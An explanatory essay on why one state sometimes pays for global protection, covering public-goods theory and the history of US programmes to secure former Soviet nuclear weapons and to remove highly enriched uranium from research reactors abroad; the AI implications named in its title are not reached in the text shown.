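# When one great power pays to protect the whole world: historical cases and what they imply for AI

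## What does it mean for one state to protect the whole world at its own expense?

Some dangers threaten every country. An asteroid could strike anywhere, a contagious disease can cross borders, and a stolen nuclear weapon could go off in almost any large city. Several times since the mid-twentieth century, one powerful state has led the effort to reduce such a danger or paid most of the cost, and the rest of the world has shared in the protection.

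From 1991 the United States paid to secure and dismantle the weapons of the former Soviet Union through its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. It also paid to remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors in other countries; the more enriched grades can go directly into a bomb. It pays for most of the search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. In the 1980s the United States led the effort to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. How far the leading state acted alone differs from case to case. Countries that still had smallpox, for instance, paid much of the cost of eradicating it.

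Whether a state might pay to protect the world from a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) depends on why paying was worthwhile in these cases and whether the problem required payment. Economists can state both questions fairly precisely.

### Why countries leave the bill to others

Protection of this kind is a global public good. Nobody can exclude a country from the benefit, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) uses the examples of deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio, coordinating international time and slowing climate change. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, counts clean air and the eradication of disease among the purest examples. He adds that pure public goods are rare, and that impure ones usually have the same problem.

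The problem is free-riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Imagine a hundred equal countries and a programme that costs 20 billion dollars and is worth 100 billion to the world. Each country would gain only 1 billion, so none would pay the 20 billion alone. Collecting an equal share of 0.2 billion from each is also hard, because one share makes almost no difference by itself, and a country that doesn't pay still benefits from whatever the others fund. If all hundred governments reason this way, the programme isn't funded, even though it is worth five times its cost.

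Mancur Olson, the American economist who worked out this logic in the 1960s, allowed for an exception. Sometimes one member of a group gains so much from a public good that it would still benefit after paying the whole cost. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" and thought it would probably get the good without any agreement or organisation.

The condition is short enough to write down. Let B be the benefit to the whole world, C the full cost, and s the share of the benefit that goes to one state. That state gains from paying for everything if

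sB > C.

The difference, sB − C, is the state's unilateral net benefit, or what it gains from acting alone minus what it pays to do so. If the disaster may never happen, B is an expected value. A programme that lowers the chance of a 10-trillion-dollar catastrophe by one percentage point has an expected benefit of 100 billion dollars, even if the catastrophe would not have happened anyway.

The hundred equal countries could instead be one large state, which receives 30 per cent of the benefit, and fourteen small ones, which receive 5 per cent each. The programme still costs 20 billion dollars and is worth 100 billion. The large state gains 30 billion, pays 20 billion and is 10 billion better off. Each small state gains 5 billion and pays nothing. No small state would have bought the programme alone, because it would have lost 15 billion, and none has a reason to contribute once it is confident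 that the large state will pay. The only country that pays receives 10 billion of the world's net gain of 80 billion.

The large state's incentive to pay can easily disappear. If the cost rises to 40 billion, the large state would spend 40 billion to gain 30 billion, so neither it nor anyone else pays, although the world as a whole would have been 60 billion better off. The same happens if the cost stays at 20 billion but the large state's share of the benefit falls to 15 per cent, perhaps because other economies have caught up with it. It would then spend 20 billion to gain 15 billion, and the world forgoes a net gain of 80 billion from a programme that is as cheap and useful as before. A large B is therefore weak evidence that somebody will pay, because one state's share of the benefit has to exceed the cost.

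Even a privileged group should expect less protection than would be worthwhile for its members as a whole, because the state that is willing to pay weighs the cost against only its own share of the benefit. Suppose the large state in the original example could extend the programme for another 10 billion dollars, which would add 25 billion to the world's benefit. Its own share of that would be 7.5 billion, less than the cost, so it would decline, and the world would miss a further net gain of 15 billion.

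### When one state's money is enough

The inequality applies only if one state can buy the good alone, and often it cannot. Barrett's main contribution was to sort global public goods by whose effort determines how much of the good there is. Whether one state can pay for a good depends a lot on which type it is.

Goods that depend on the single largest effort are the best suited to a single payer. Barrett calls them single best efforts and says states can supply them "unilaterally or minilaterally", that is, alone or in a small group. If one spacecraft pushes an asteroid off course, everyone is safe, and a second spacecraft adds nothing. Satellite navigation, from Anomaly's review, is a less dramatic example. One state's money can be enough for such goods, and whether the state provides them depends almost entirely on whether sB > C.

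Weakest-link goods are at the other extreme, because they depend on the least effort made anywhere. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) retells the standard example, which comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. The people of a circular island build a dike around it, each on his own stretch of coast, and the island floods if the lowest stretch is too low. Disease eradication works the same way, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Extra effort at home brings a rich state no closer to eradication if its neighbours do less.

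The economist Hal Varian put this into a small model in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Each party gets a value v if the system holds and bears a cost c for each unit of effort. When the lowest effort decides the outcome, the party with the lowest ratio of v to c sets the level of safety for everyone. When the highest effort decides it, the party with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free ride. If the parties value safety equally but their costs differ, adding more of them makes the system more reliable under the highest-effort rule but less reliable under the lowest-effort rule, where a newcomer with a higher cost than everyone else would lower the level of safety for all.

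So one state's money can be enough to provide a weakest-link good only if that state can spend it on another state's share of the work. When it can, a fairly small sum may be enough. Suppose that a vaccination campaign would cost a poor country 3 million dollars and bring it benefits worth 1 million, while a rich country would gain 50 million from the end of the disease. The rich country need only supply the missing 2 million. But the poor country's government has to let the vaccinators in, and somebody there has to run the campaign. Foreign money guarantees neither. There may also be several rich countries able to help, and each may wait for the others to pay. Anomaly fairly objects that Barrett ignores this last problem when he argues that weakest-link goods give rich nations a reason to strengthen weak ones.

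Aggregate-effort goods depend on the sum of what everyone does. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, as Anomaly remarks, but the large emitters all count. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost again supplies the entire effort. The model sets no limit on how much one party can do, but in practice a state that produces a quarter of the world's emissions can eliminate only that quarter, unless it pays other countries to cut theirs. What it spends may achieve a worthwhile reduction and still leave most of the danger in place.

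The alternative to paying other countries is to change their incentives. Anomaly, following Barrett, contrasts two treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, threatened countries that stayed outside with trade sanctions once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free-ride on their efforts. Anomaly thinks this comparison leaves out an important difference in price, because ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap and effective substitutes and fossil fuels at the time did not. Price also matters for a lone payer, since a low C can make protection worth paying for even when s is small.

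Mutual restraint, which Barrett describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do", is the type of good that one state's money can do least to secure. The good exists only while every state involved refrains from something, such as building a weapon. A state can hold back its own programme, but that does not stop anyone else's. It can pay others to hold back too, but it must then find a way to check that they do. Restraint is also risky in a way that paying for an asteroid telescope is not, because a state that holds back while a rival goes ahead may end up worse off than if neither had held back.

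People may also disagree about whether the restraint is a good at all. Barrett treats a global ban on reproductive cloning as a public good, and Anomaly grants that most people might benefit from it. He objects when Barrett extends the idea to therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, which may bring medical benefits and on which many people have no settled opinion. He thinks the public goods framework works for outcomes that everyone can readily recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. The absence of smallpox meets that standard more easily than the absence of a technology that some governments want.

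Real cases seldom match one type exactly. Arce and Sandler argue that most international problems are milder versions, in which the largest or smallest effort matters most but the others still matter. They cite the two polio vaccines, Salk's and Sabin's, as a case where the second-best effort still did good, and they put preventing nuclear proliferation in the same class. One danger can also call for goods of different types. A single laboratory can develop a vaccine for the whole world, but every country where the disease circulates must use it to eradicate the disease.

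### When two states could pay

Having more than one possible payer can be a disadvantage. Suppose the 20-billion-dollar programme is a single-best-effort good, and two large states would each gain 30 billion from it. If one pays, it nets 10 billion and the other nets 30 billion. If both launch the programme separately, the second effort is wasted and each nets 10 billion. If neither does, both get nothing. Each state would rather pay than go without the programme, but would much rather the other paid.

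Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve. It has two stable outcomes. In each, one government pays and the other waits, but the situation does not determine which one pays. If the two governments cannot coordinate and each in effect leaves its choice to chance, they are in equilibrium when each pays with a probability of one third. A government that waits then expects to gain a third of 30 billion, the same 10 billion that it would net by paying. The chance that neither pays is two thirds times two thirds, or about 44 per cent, whereas a single large state in the same position would have gone ahead with the programme.

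Arce and Sandler give a gentler example. Either side can spend 2 to give both a benefit of 3, or both can spend 2 and each get a benefit of 4. Each side then pays half the time, and one time in four nobody does. They call this difficulty "the curse of symmetry", a phrase from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, because two identical parties have no obvious way to settle which of them should bear the cost. Their remedy is for an institution or a recognised leader to give each side an outside signal when it is its turn to pay.

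In Varian's model, a state that commits first to contributing nothing may also leave the other to pay for all of the good, even if the first state values it slightly more. This works only between states with similar stakes, because a state that cares far more than anyone else will prefer to pay, and the others know it. A similar problem arises when a coalition pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a small subgroup may gain enough from a good to cover the cost from its own members' contributions, but then has a collective action problem of its own.

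### Dominant states and the terms they set

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that a stable world economy is a public good, and that in a world of small and medium-sized countries, each will leave it to the others to provide. He concluded that there has to be "a stabilizer, one stabilizer" (quoted in the article *Hegemonic stability theory*). The theory is named after the hegemon, a state much larger than all the others. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) restates its core: the hegemon's share of the benefit exceeds the total cost (again, sB > C), so it pays, and smaller nations benefit for free. Supporters of the theory point to open trade under British leadership in the mid-nineteenth century and American leadership in the mid-twentieth, and to protectionism between the world wars, when no state led.

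Two good periods and one bad one are not a strong test. A more basic objection is that a state strong enough to supply the good is also strong enough to design it. Duncan Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, warned that the theory conflated a "benevolent" strand, in which the leading state provides public goods to everyone else, with a "coercive" one, in which it may use its power to make the others contribute or comply. Carvalho and colleagues assume that large states ordinarily prefer a trading system based on power, because their size lets them extract more from each bargain. They argue that only a true hegemon gains from paying for fixed rules, because smaller countries would otherwise stay away for fear of exploitation. They also argue that the United States no longer appears willing to underwrite the rules and that China has shown no desire to take over.

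Joanne Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reports that critics have also denied that free trade is a public good, though she thinks they overstate their case. The critics have a point, because a government can shut a country out of its market but not out of the benefits of eradicating smallpox. Kindleberger's evidence comes from free trade, which gives the leading state unusual room to reward and punish, so his optimism and his critics' suspicion may both apply less to asteroid defence than to trade. But whoever pays for a purer public good still chooses which danger to deal with, how much protection to buy and when to stop.

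### Five tests

The theory predicts that one state will protect everyone at its own expense when five conditions are met. A state may still pay something when one of them is not met, but something else must then explain the payment or the protection.

1. The payer's own gain exceeds its cost. This is sB > C, on the estimates that the government had when it decided and not on what historians know now.
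2. One state's effort is enough. Deflecting an asteroid meets this condition. Eradicating a disease does not, unless the payer can work through the countries where the disease survives.
3. Other states need not change their conduct. If they must close a reactor, ban a chemical or give up a weapon, the payer needs their consent or some means of pressure, and its budget is only part of the story.
4. Money is what is needed. Some problems wait on knowledge that nobody has yet, or on access that a foreign government refuses, and more spending may not shift them.
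5. Paying gives no rival an advantage. The inequality counts only what the payer gains and spends. A government that also cares about its position relative to a competitor may refuse a bargain that would leave it richer and safer, if the competitor would gain more.

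## Why did the United States pay to secure Soviet nuclear weapons?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Joseph Harahan counts about 27,000 of them in *With Courage and Persistence* (2014), the official history of the American aid programme. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus now had the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world. A single Soviet rocket army, based in Ukraine and Belarus, had over 1,300 warheads, more than the strategic forces of Britain, France and China combined.

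The material for making bombs was often easier to reach than the warheads, which soldiers guarded. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, a 2012 review for the US Congress, cites an official estimate of about 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material at 105 sites, enough for around 41,000 warheads. Experts told Congress in 1996 that security at Russian facilities was crumbling and that the sites lacked accounting procedures, so a thief might take material without anyone noticing. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, quotes a description of highly enriched uranium "protected by padlock only".

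American officials also feared that some of the people who knew how to build the weapons would sell their knowledge to a government that wanted a bomb. The Soviet nuclear complex had between 30,000 and 70,000 senior scientists and engineers, many of them in closed cities where they had enjoyed good pay and high standing. In the early 1990s, Russia sometimes failed to pay them for months.

### From rail cars to research grants

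In November 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar law, which allowed the Defense Department to spend 400 million dollars to reduce these dangers. The programme lasted more than twenty years, although many in Washington had expected a quick job of locking up the weapons and helping to take them apart. The Energy and State Departments, which had lent their experts from the start, took over parts of the work in the mid-1990s with their own budgets.

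The work began with moving the warheads. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had promised to return theirs to Russia, and a warhead is easier to attack on a train than in a bunker. The United States supplied armoured blankets, shipping containers, safer rail cars and accident-response vehicles. Later it paid for the shipments themselves, including 45 trainloads in 2004. Transport came first partly because both sides found it easier to agree on transport and storage than on destruction.

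The US Defense Department bought fences, alarms and inventory systems for Russian warhead storage sites. It also provided more than 26,000 containers for the uranium and plutonium that Russia removed from dismantled warheads, and helped build a heavily protected facility at Mayak to store this material.

The United States also paid to destroy the missiles, silos, bombers and submarines built to deliver the warheads. The START treaty of 1991 already obliged the Soviet Union's successors to eliminate many of them, and the United States provided the equipment and expertise. It spent about $1.7 billion on this work in Russia, $591 million in Ukraine, $65 million in Kazakhstan and $3 million in Belarus. The Clinton administration and some outside analysts believed that the offer of help also helped persuade the three smaller states to give up their weapons.

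The Energy Department worked to secure the sites that held nuclear material. It first added barriers to slow thieves down, such as hardened doors, locks, fences and gate barriers. It then installed systems designed for each site, including detectors, central alarms and electronic access controls, and tried to move the material into fewer buildings. By September 2007 the department reported that it had finished upgrades at 193 buildings, nearly 90 per cent of those on its list. It also put radiation detectors at border crossings and other transit points in case material got out.

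The United States also paid to help end plutonium production and to support weapons scientists. Russia still had three reactors making plutonium for weapons, and it refused to shut them because they also supplied heat and electricity to the cities of Tomsk and Krasnoyarsk. The United States therefore paid for fossil-fuel plants to replace them. Together with Japan, the European Union and Russia, it also set up a centre in Moscow that gave research grants to scientists. By early 2010 the centre had awarded 836.5 million dollars, and the grants had supported more than 70,000 scientists. Most of them spent fewer than 50 days a year on these projects and kept their main jobs, so the grants supplemented their income.

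The Defense Department also helped Russia build a plant at Shchuch'ye to destroy nerve gas and improved security at former Soviet biological laboratories. Both projects were large, and Congress argued about the nerve gas plant for years.

### Project Sapphire

In most of this work, the Americans left the dangerous material in place and improved the security around it. In Kazakhstan, they had a chance to remove it. A metallurgical plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk, in the east of the country, held about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium left over from a Soviet programme to make submarine fuel, enough for twenty or more bombs. Kazakhstan's government had no use for the uranium and told the Americans about it.

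The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2012), which Senator Sam Nunn went on to chair, describes what followed as "a secret operation". In the autumn of 1994, an American team spent several weeks at the plant, packing the uranium into containers for air transport. In November, US Air Force cargo planes flew it to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware. Trucks then took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government already stored uranium. The United States compensated Kazakhstan with money and goods.

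Removing the uranium solved problems that a fence would not have. A fence needs guards and repairs for as long as the uranium sits behind it, and it doesn't stop the guards from stealing the uranium themselves. Once the planes had left with the uranium, nobody could steal it from Ust-Kamenogorsk, and nobody had to keep paying to protect it there.

But Sapphire was an unusually favourable case. The owner wanted to get rid of the material, a few aircraft could carry it all, and the United States had somewhere to put it. The 600 kilograms were about a thousandth of the weapons-usable material in the former Soviet Union, and Russia held most of the rest and intended to keep it.

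### What it cost, and who else paid

Between the fiscal years 1992 and 2012, Congress authorised about 8.8 billion dollars for the Defense Department's programme, which is the part that officially bears the name Cooperative Threat Reduction. It authorised 1.6 billion of this in the first four years, 2.4 billion from 1996 to 2001 and 4.8 billion from 2002 to 2012. With the Energy and State Departments included, the Congressional Research Service puts the total at more than 13 billion dollars. A later review, the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), adds figures for chemical weapons. The main items were these:

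| What the United States paid for | Department | Fiscal years | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securing nuclear material and warhead sites, and detecting smuggling | Energy | 1993–2012 | nearly 5,000 |
| Eliminating missiles, silos, bombers and submarines | Defense | 1993–2012 | 2,405 |
| Reducing biological threats | Defense | 1997–2011 | about 1,100 |
| Destroying Russian chemical weapons | Defense | up to 2014 | about 1,000 |
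| Security at warhead stores | Defense | 1995–2010 | 832 |
| Containers and a store for material from warheads | Defense | 1992–2001 | 484 |
| Moving warheads safely | Defense | 1992–2011 | 409 |
| Grants from the Moscow science centre | State (at first Defense) | 1994–2009 | about 220 |

These were small sums for the Pentagon. Its budget in the 1990s was roughly 250 to 300 billion dollars a year, so 400 million was less than a fifth of 1 per cent of it. Even around 2000, when all three departments together were spending about a billion dollars a year, the total was equal to about a third of 1 per cent of the defence budget.

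Other countries also paid. The United States provided about 220 million (27 per cent) of the 803 million dollars that the Moscow science centre had received by 2009. A European consortium led by Germany built a separate plant at Gorny to destroy blister agents, and by the end of 2003 six other countries had put 69 million dollars into the American-led plant at Shchuch'ye. Britain, France, Japan and other allies pledged 700 million towards disposing of Russian plutonium. From 2002 the G8 Global Partnership brought in further donors.

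Russia's share is harder to judge. The Nunn-Lugar law required each recipient to make "a substantial investment" of its own resources, but Congress never defined how much that was. Much of Russia's contribution was in kind, such as land, buildings and guards. When Congress resumed funding for the nerve gas plant, it asked Russia to commit at least 25 million dollars a year to destroying chemical weapons. Russia also agreed in the 1990s to pay half of a 160-million-dollar plan to convert its plutonium reactors. The expected cost then more than doubled, and after the financial crisis of 1998 Russia concluded that it could not pay its half.

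The United States led the effort and provided most of the foreign money, but it did not act alone. Every project took place on another government's territory and needed that government's permission, and most of the money for the scientists came from other sources.

### "Assisting ourselves"

The law's sponsors presented it as defence spending. Nunn told the Senate that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction or the greatest proliferation of nuclear weapons in history. Senator Joe Biden said that the United States would be "assisting ourselves". William Perry, Defense Secretary under Clinton, called the programme "defense by other means".

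They were claiming that sB > C, meaning that America's own share of the benefit was large enough to justify the cost. This is easy to believe for the missiles, because the rocket army in Ukraine and Belarus had orders to be ready to fire at both the United States and China. Destroying such missiles mostly benefits the countries they target, so it is hardly a global public good. Stolen uranium is a more general danger, but American officials thought their own country was a likely target. In January 2001 a task force for the Energy Department called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material "the most urgent unmet national security threat to the United States".

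A rough calculation suggests that the programme didn't have to reduce the risk by much to be worth the money. Suppose that a nuclear explosion in an American city would cost the United States a trillion dollars. Spending the whole $13 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of one such explosion over twenty years by 1.3 percentage points, even without counting the benefit to other countries. Nobody knows whether the programme lowered the risk by that much, but senators didn't need extravagant assumptions to justify voting for it.

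They also argued that dismantling a weapon was a better use of defence money than preparing to face it. Opponents wanted the money for American forces. The Heritage Foundation's *The Defense Budget for Defense* called Nunn-Lugar "a foreign aid program" and, in its subtitle, proposed spending the money on the B-2 bomber. One B-2 cost about 2 billion dollars, including its share of development costs. The United States spent slightly more, 2.4 billion dollars over two decades, on eliminating Soviet missiles, silos, bombers and submarines in all four countries.

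This comparison makes the programme look somewhat better than it was. The START treaty would have led to some of the same reductions without American money. The comparison also shows a saving only if the United States could then spend less on its own forces, which is doubtful while Russia kept thousands of warheads. I would not use the price of a bomber to measure what the programme was worth, but it does show that the cost was low by military standards.

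Finally, the sponsors argued that Russia could not do the work by itself. The Congressional Research Service says that when the two governments signed their first agreement, in 1992, Russia lacked both the money and the political will to secure its weapons and material. This made foreign money useful, because a state that neglects its uranium out of poverty may accept help, while one that neglects it deliberately probably won't.

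### Fences without access

Under their 1992 agreement, the two governments first had to settle the legal status of American staff and equipment, and little of the first year's money was paid out on time. After that, the main obstacle was that the Americans could not improve security at sites Russia would not let them see.

The Defense Department bought 123 kilometres of fencing for warhead stores. Russia's Ministry of Defence said it would put up the fences itself, but reportedly made little progress. The Americans also bought and tested more advanced equipment, but could not install it because the ministry would not let them inside the stores. An agreement in February 2003 gave them some access. Presidents Bush and Putin promised in 2005 to speed up the work, and the Defense and Energy Departments reported that they had completed it by the end of 2008. At some other nuclear sites, the Energy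 Department worked from photographs and diagrams when it could not send anyone. Four military biological facilities were especially hard to enter.

Both sides were suspicious. A study by the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, found that Russians were generally very satisfied with the help. But some high-ranking Russian officials complained that the programme wasted money and gave American specialists access to state secrets, which they called unacceptable and even humiliating.

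A dispute over liability caused a different kind of delay. The 1992 agreement made Russia responsible for any accident during the work, even one that an American contractor had caused. Russia later objected, arguing that contractors should at least be liable for sabotage. The dispute held up the plan to dispose of plutonium and ended an Energy Department programme to create civilian jobs in the closed nuclear cities. That programme took on no new projects after 2003. The two governments renewed their main agreement in June 2006, days before it would have expired.

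Taxes and contractors reduced how much of the money reached its target. In 1999, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found that American weapons laboratories had received nearly half the money from another Energy Department programme for weapons scientists. After paying Russian taxes and fees, the Russian institutes kept only about a third. Congress responded by limiting the laboratories to 35 per cent and telling the administration to negotiate an exemption from Russian taxes.

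Spending money at home can help a programme that needs votes every year, because it gives American firms and laboratories a reason to defend it. But if only a third of the money reaches the institutes where the scientists work, the United States spends three dollars to deliver one, and a programme that would otherwise be worthwhile could stop being worth its cost.

Congress also made the aid conditional on the president certifying each year that the recipient was committed to, among other things, obeying arms control agreements, respecting human rights and avoiding excessive military modernisation. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify Russia because of doubts about its chemical and biological weapons, and many projects stalled until Congress allowed a waiver. Congress abolished the requirement in its defence legislation for 2008.

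### Did American aid pay for Russian weapons?

The most serious objection was that the aid made Russia stronger. If the United States paid to dismantle old Russian weapons, Russia could spend the money it saved on new ones. Senator Malcolm Wallop raised this objection in the 1991 debate, and Donald Rumsfeld raised it again ten years later at his confirmation hearing for Defense Secretary.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the harshest case against the programme in a briefing published during the Clinton years. It argued that the programme had achieved very little and had drifted into side projects such as housing for retired Soviet officers. It also argued that the aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and freed resources for the war in Chechnya and for new weapons. It recommended ending the funding.

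These two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a programme that had spent little and done little can't have relieved the Russian budget by much. Cato's own briefing says the programme had not yet had the chance to waste much money.

The complaint about results was fair at the time, because the programme started slowly, but it looks much weaker given the following fifteen years. In the mid-1990s, Congress also banned spending the money on officers' housing. But some waste continued. The United States spent nearly 100 million dollars on a plant to dispose of liquid missile fuel, and in 2002 Russia announced that it had no fuel for the plant, having used much of the fuel to launch rockets into space.

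The argument that aid freed money for the Russian military depends on what Russia would have spent on security without it. Suppose the United States spends $100 million on securing a group of sites, and Russia would otherwise have spent $30 million on them. The aid frees $30 million for tanks or missiles, and the other $70 million buys security that would not have existed. If Russia would not have spent anything on the sites, the aid frees no money for weapons.

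Without American money, Russia would probably have funded little of the work of guarding nuclear material and supporting weapons scientists in the 1990s. Its government was leaving weapons designers unpaid for months, so it was unlikely to buy alarms for a research institute. Russia would probably have funded more of the work of eliminating missiles and submarines, since treaties required it to eliminate many of them and it would have had to find some of the money. So I think the critics were partly right about the missile and submarine work, which produced the programme's most impressive numbers.

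The objections to American funding grew stronger over time. In *Why Should We Underwrite Russian Rearmament?*, Gabriel Schoenfeld accepts that the early help was prudent but argues that the case for it disappeared once Russia had become stable and fairly prosperous. By then, he argues, Moscow could afford to look after its own weapons, and it had an even stronger interest than Washington in their safety. The Congressional Research Service likewise reports that by 2012 Russia could finance many of the projects itself, and that some observers thought it more than willing to do so. Russia's recovery weakened the case for continuing to pay, but it didn't make the earlier spending a mistake.

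Critics also charged that American grants went to people who were still designing Russian weapons. In 1995 the General Accounting Office found that some scientists with grants from the Moscow centre might still work for institutes engaged in weapons research. The State Department replied that it had always meant the grants to supplement the scientists' pay, and it later tightened its audits. The result disappointed anyone hoping to shrink Russia's weapons complex. But the original fear was that scientists would work for foreign bomb programmes, and a physicist who stayed at a Russian laboratory was not doing that.

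### What the scorecard counts

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), the Pentagon's last to cover the work in Russia, records 7,616 warheads deactivated by the end of May 2013, out of about 13,300 in 1994. It also lists 926 land-based intercontinental missiles, 695 submarine-launched missiles, 498 missile silos, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines as eliminated. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left.

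Those are large reductions, but "deactivated" did not necessarily mean dismantled. The agency's trains carried deactivated warheads to storage as well as to dismantlement sites, so some of the 7,616 may have stayed in storage. The United States could not easily check. After more than eight years of negotiation, the two governments had still not agreed on how to confirm that the material stored at Mayak came from dismantled warheads.

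A bigger problem is that supporters justified the programme largely by the danger of theft, which none of these numbers measures. A missile in a crewed and guarded silo was one of the harder things to steal in the former Soviet Union. Destroying it reduced the danger of nuclear war and removed a weapon aimed at Americans, but may have done almost nothing to stop a technician with a key to a storeroom from stealing what was inside.

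The Energy Department's figures come closer, but in 2006 the department stopped reporting the share of nuclear material it had secured and began reporting the share of buildings. A building with a few kilograms then counts as much as one with several tonnes. Security is also partly a weakest-link good. If nine storerooms out of ten have new locks, a thief who can choose will go to the tenth, so the danger may have fallen by much less than 90 per cent. It may still have fallen a good deal, because many thefts are committed by insiders, who can only steal from the place where they work.

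To estimate how many thefts the programme prevented, one would need to know how many people would have tried, how often they would have succeeded, and what Russia would have done to stop them without American help. Records of past thefts are unreliable because the sites that were easiest to rob also kept the worst inventory records. Better record-keeping could have made the problem look worse at first by revealing losses nobody had noticed.

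No terrorist has ever exploded a nuclear bomb. This could be because the programme worked, because few people tried to steal the material, or because those who tried found no buyer. Nunn and Lugar acknowledged in their foreword to Harahan's history that it is "impossible to determine what tragedies may have been avoided".

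## Why did the United States pay to remove bomb-grade uranium from other countries' research reactors?

A thief could also look for bomb material outside the former Soviet Union. *Project Vinca* (Bleek 2003) reports that more than 130 research reactors in over 40 countries still ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 2003. These reactors produce neutrons rather than electricity, and scientists use the neutrons to study materials and make medical isotopes. Most of the reactors held only a little HEU, but some had enough for one or more bombs, and many were on university campuses with hardly any security. Fresh fuel, which hasn't yet been used in a reactor, is only slightly radioactive, so a thief could carry it away without heavy shielding.

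Most of this fuel came from the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Over the next 15 years, both superpowers and a few other suppliers sent research reactors abroad, many of which ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU). The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 offered countries such help in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. Reactor designers liked HEU because a small core rich in uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, gives an intense supply of neutrons.

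### Converting the reactor and removing the fuel

Ending the danger at a reactor takes two steps. The operator first converts it to run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235 and can't be used in a practical bomb without further enrichment. The highly enriched uranium (HEU) then goes back to its supplier, or to another country that can store or dilute it. Old HEU fuel left at a converted reactor could still be stolen, and a reactor that gave up its fuel without converting would soon need more HEU.

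Conversion can be difficult because the fuel has to hold nearly five times as much uranium to keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the same space. A hundred grams of uranium-235 comes in about 108 grams of uranium at 93 per cent enrichment, but in about 506 grams at 19.75 per cent. Many reactors had room for the extra uranium because their fuel was mostly aluminium. The most powerful ones had small, tightly packed cores and could not convert without a denser fuel. The Energy Department began working on conversion in 1978, and its budget request for 2027 still includes money for new fuels.

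For many operators, the more pressing problem was what to do with spent fuel. In the 1980s the Department of Energy took back American HEU fuel, but that arrangement lapsed. In 1996 it offered to accept about 20 tonnes of spent fuel from foreign reactors over thirteen years. Any operator whose reactor could run on LEU had to commit to converting before the United States would take its fuel, so the offer was in effect an incentive to convert. Reactors that had no suitable LEU fuel or were due to close were exempt from this condition, and new reactors were excluded from the offer altogether.

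The United States also charged some countries for taking back their fuel. Under the Department of Energy's *Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1996), the notice that set the fees, operators in high-income countries paid for shipping and up to 4,500 dollars per kilogram of HEU fuel, counting the metal around the uranium. The United States covered all costs for other countries. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs these programmes, doubled the maximum in stages, to 9,000 dollars from 2016, and set a minimum of 200,000 dollars per shipment in its *Revised Fee Policy for Acceptance of Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2012). A rich country returning 500 kilograms of fuel could therefore owe fees of 2.25 million dollars under the first policy and 4.5 million under the second, while a poorer country would owe nothing.

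This was a sensible way to spend a limited budget, because an operator in a rich country would probably pay to get rid of its spent fuel, while one in a poor country might leave it where it was.

By 2004 the Department of Energy had received only about 35 per cent of the fuel elements it had forecast under the offer, according to its *Revision of the Record of Decision for a Nuclear Weapons Nonproliferation Policy*. Some countries had used their fuel more slowly than expected or made other arrangements for it. Delays in developing the new LEU fuels also held back conversions.

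### Taking back Soviet fuel

The 1996 offer covered only uranium enriched in the United States. In 1999 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began discussing how to return Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia. Progress was slow, partly because of disputes over cost. In September 2003 the United States paid to fly 14 kilograms of HEU from Romania to Russia, which American officials called the first shipment under the emerging agreement.

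In 2004 the Energy Department combined reactor conversion and both kinds of fuel return in its Global Threat Reduction Initiative. Bleek had argued a year earlier for a single office like this, because the existing programmes were a patchwork and each removal had to start almost from scratch. By 2015, when Uzbekistan gave up its last HEU, the United States and its partners had removed all Russian-origin HEU from 11 countries, according to an NNSA statement in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*. At that point the NNSA counted 28 countries, plus Taiwan, that had given up all their HEU.

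The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* reports that by the end of September 2025 the programme had converted 111 reactors and isotope plants or confirmed that they had shut down. In May 2026 the NNSA (2026) reported that over 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium had been removed or otherwise dealt with since 1996. World Nuclear News's *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela* gives the IAEA's figure for HEU alone as more than 6,930 kilograms.

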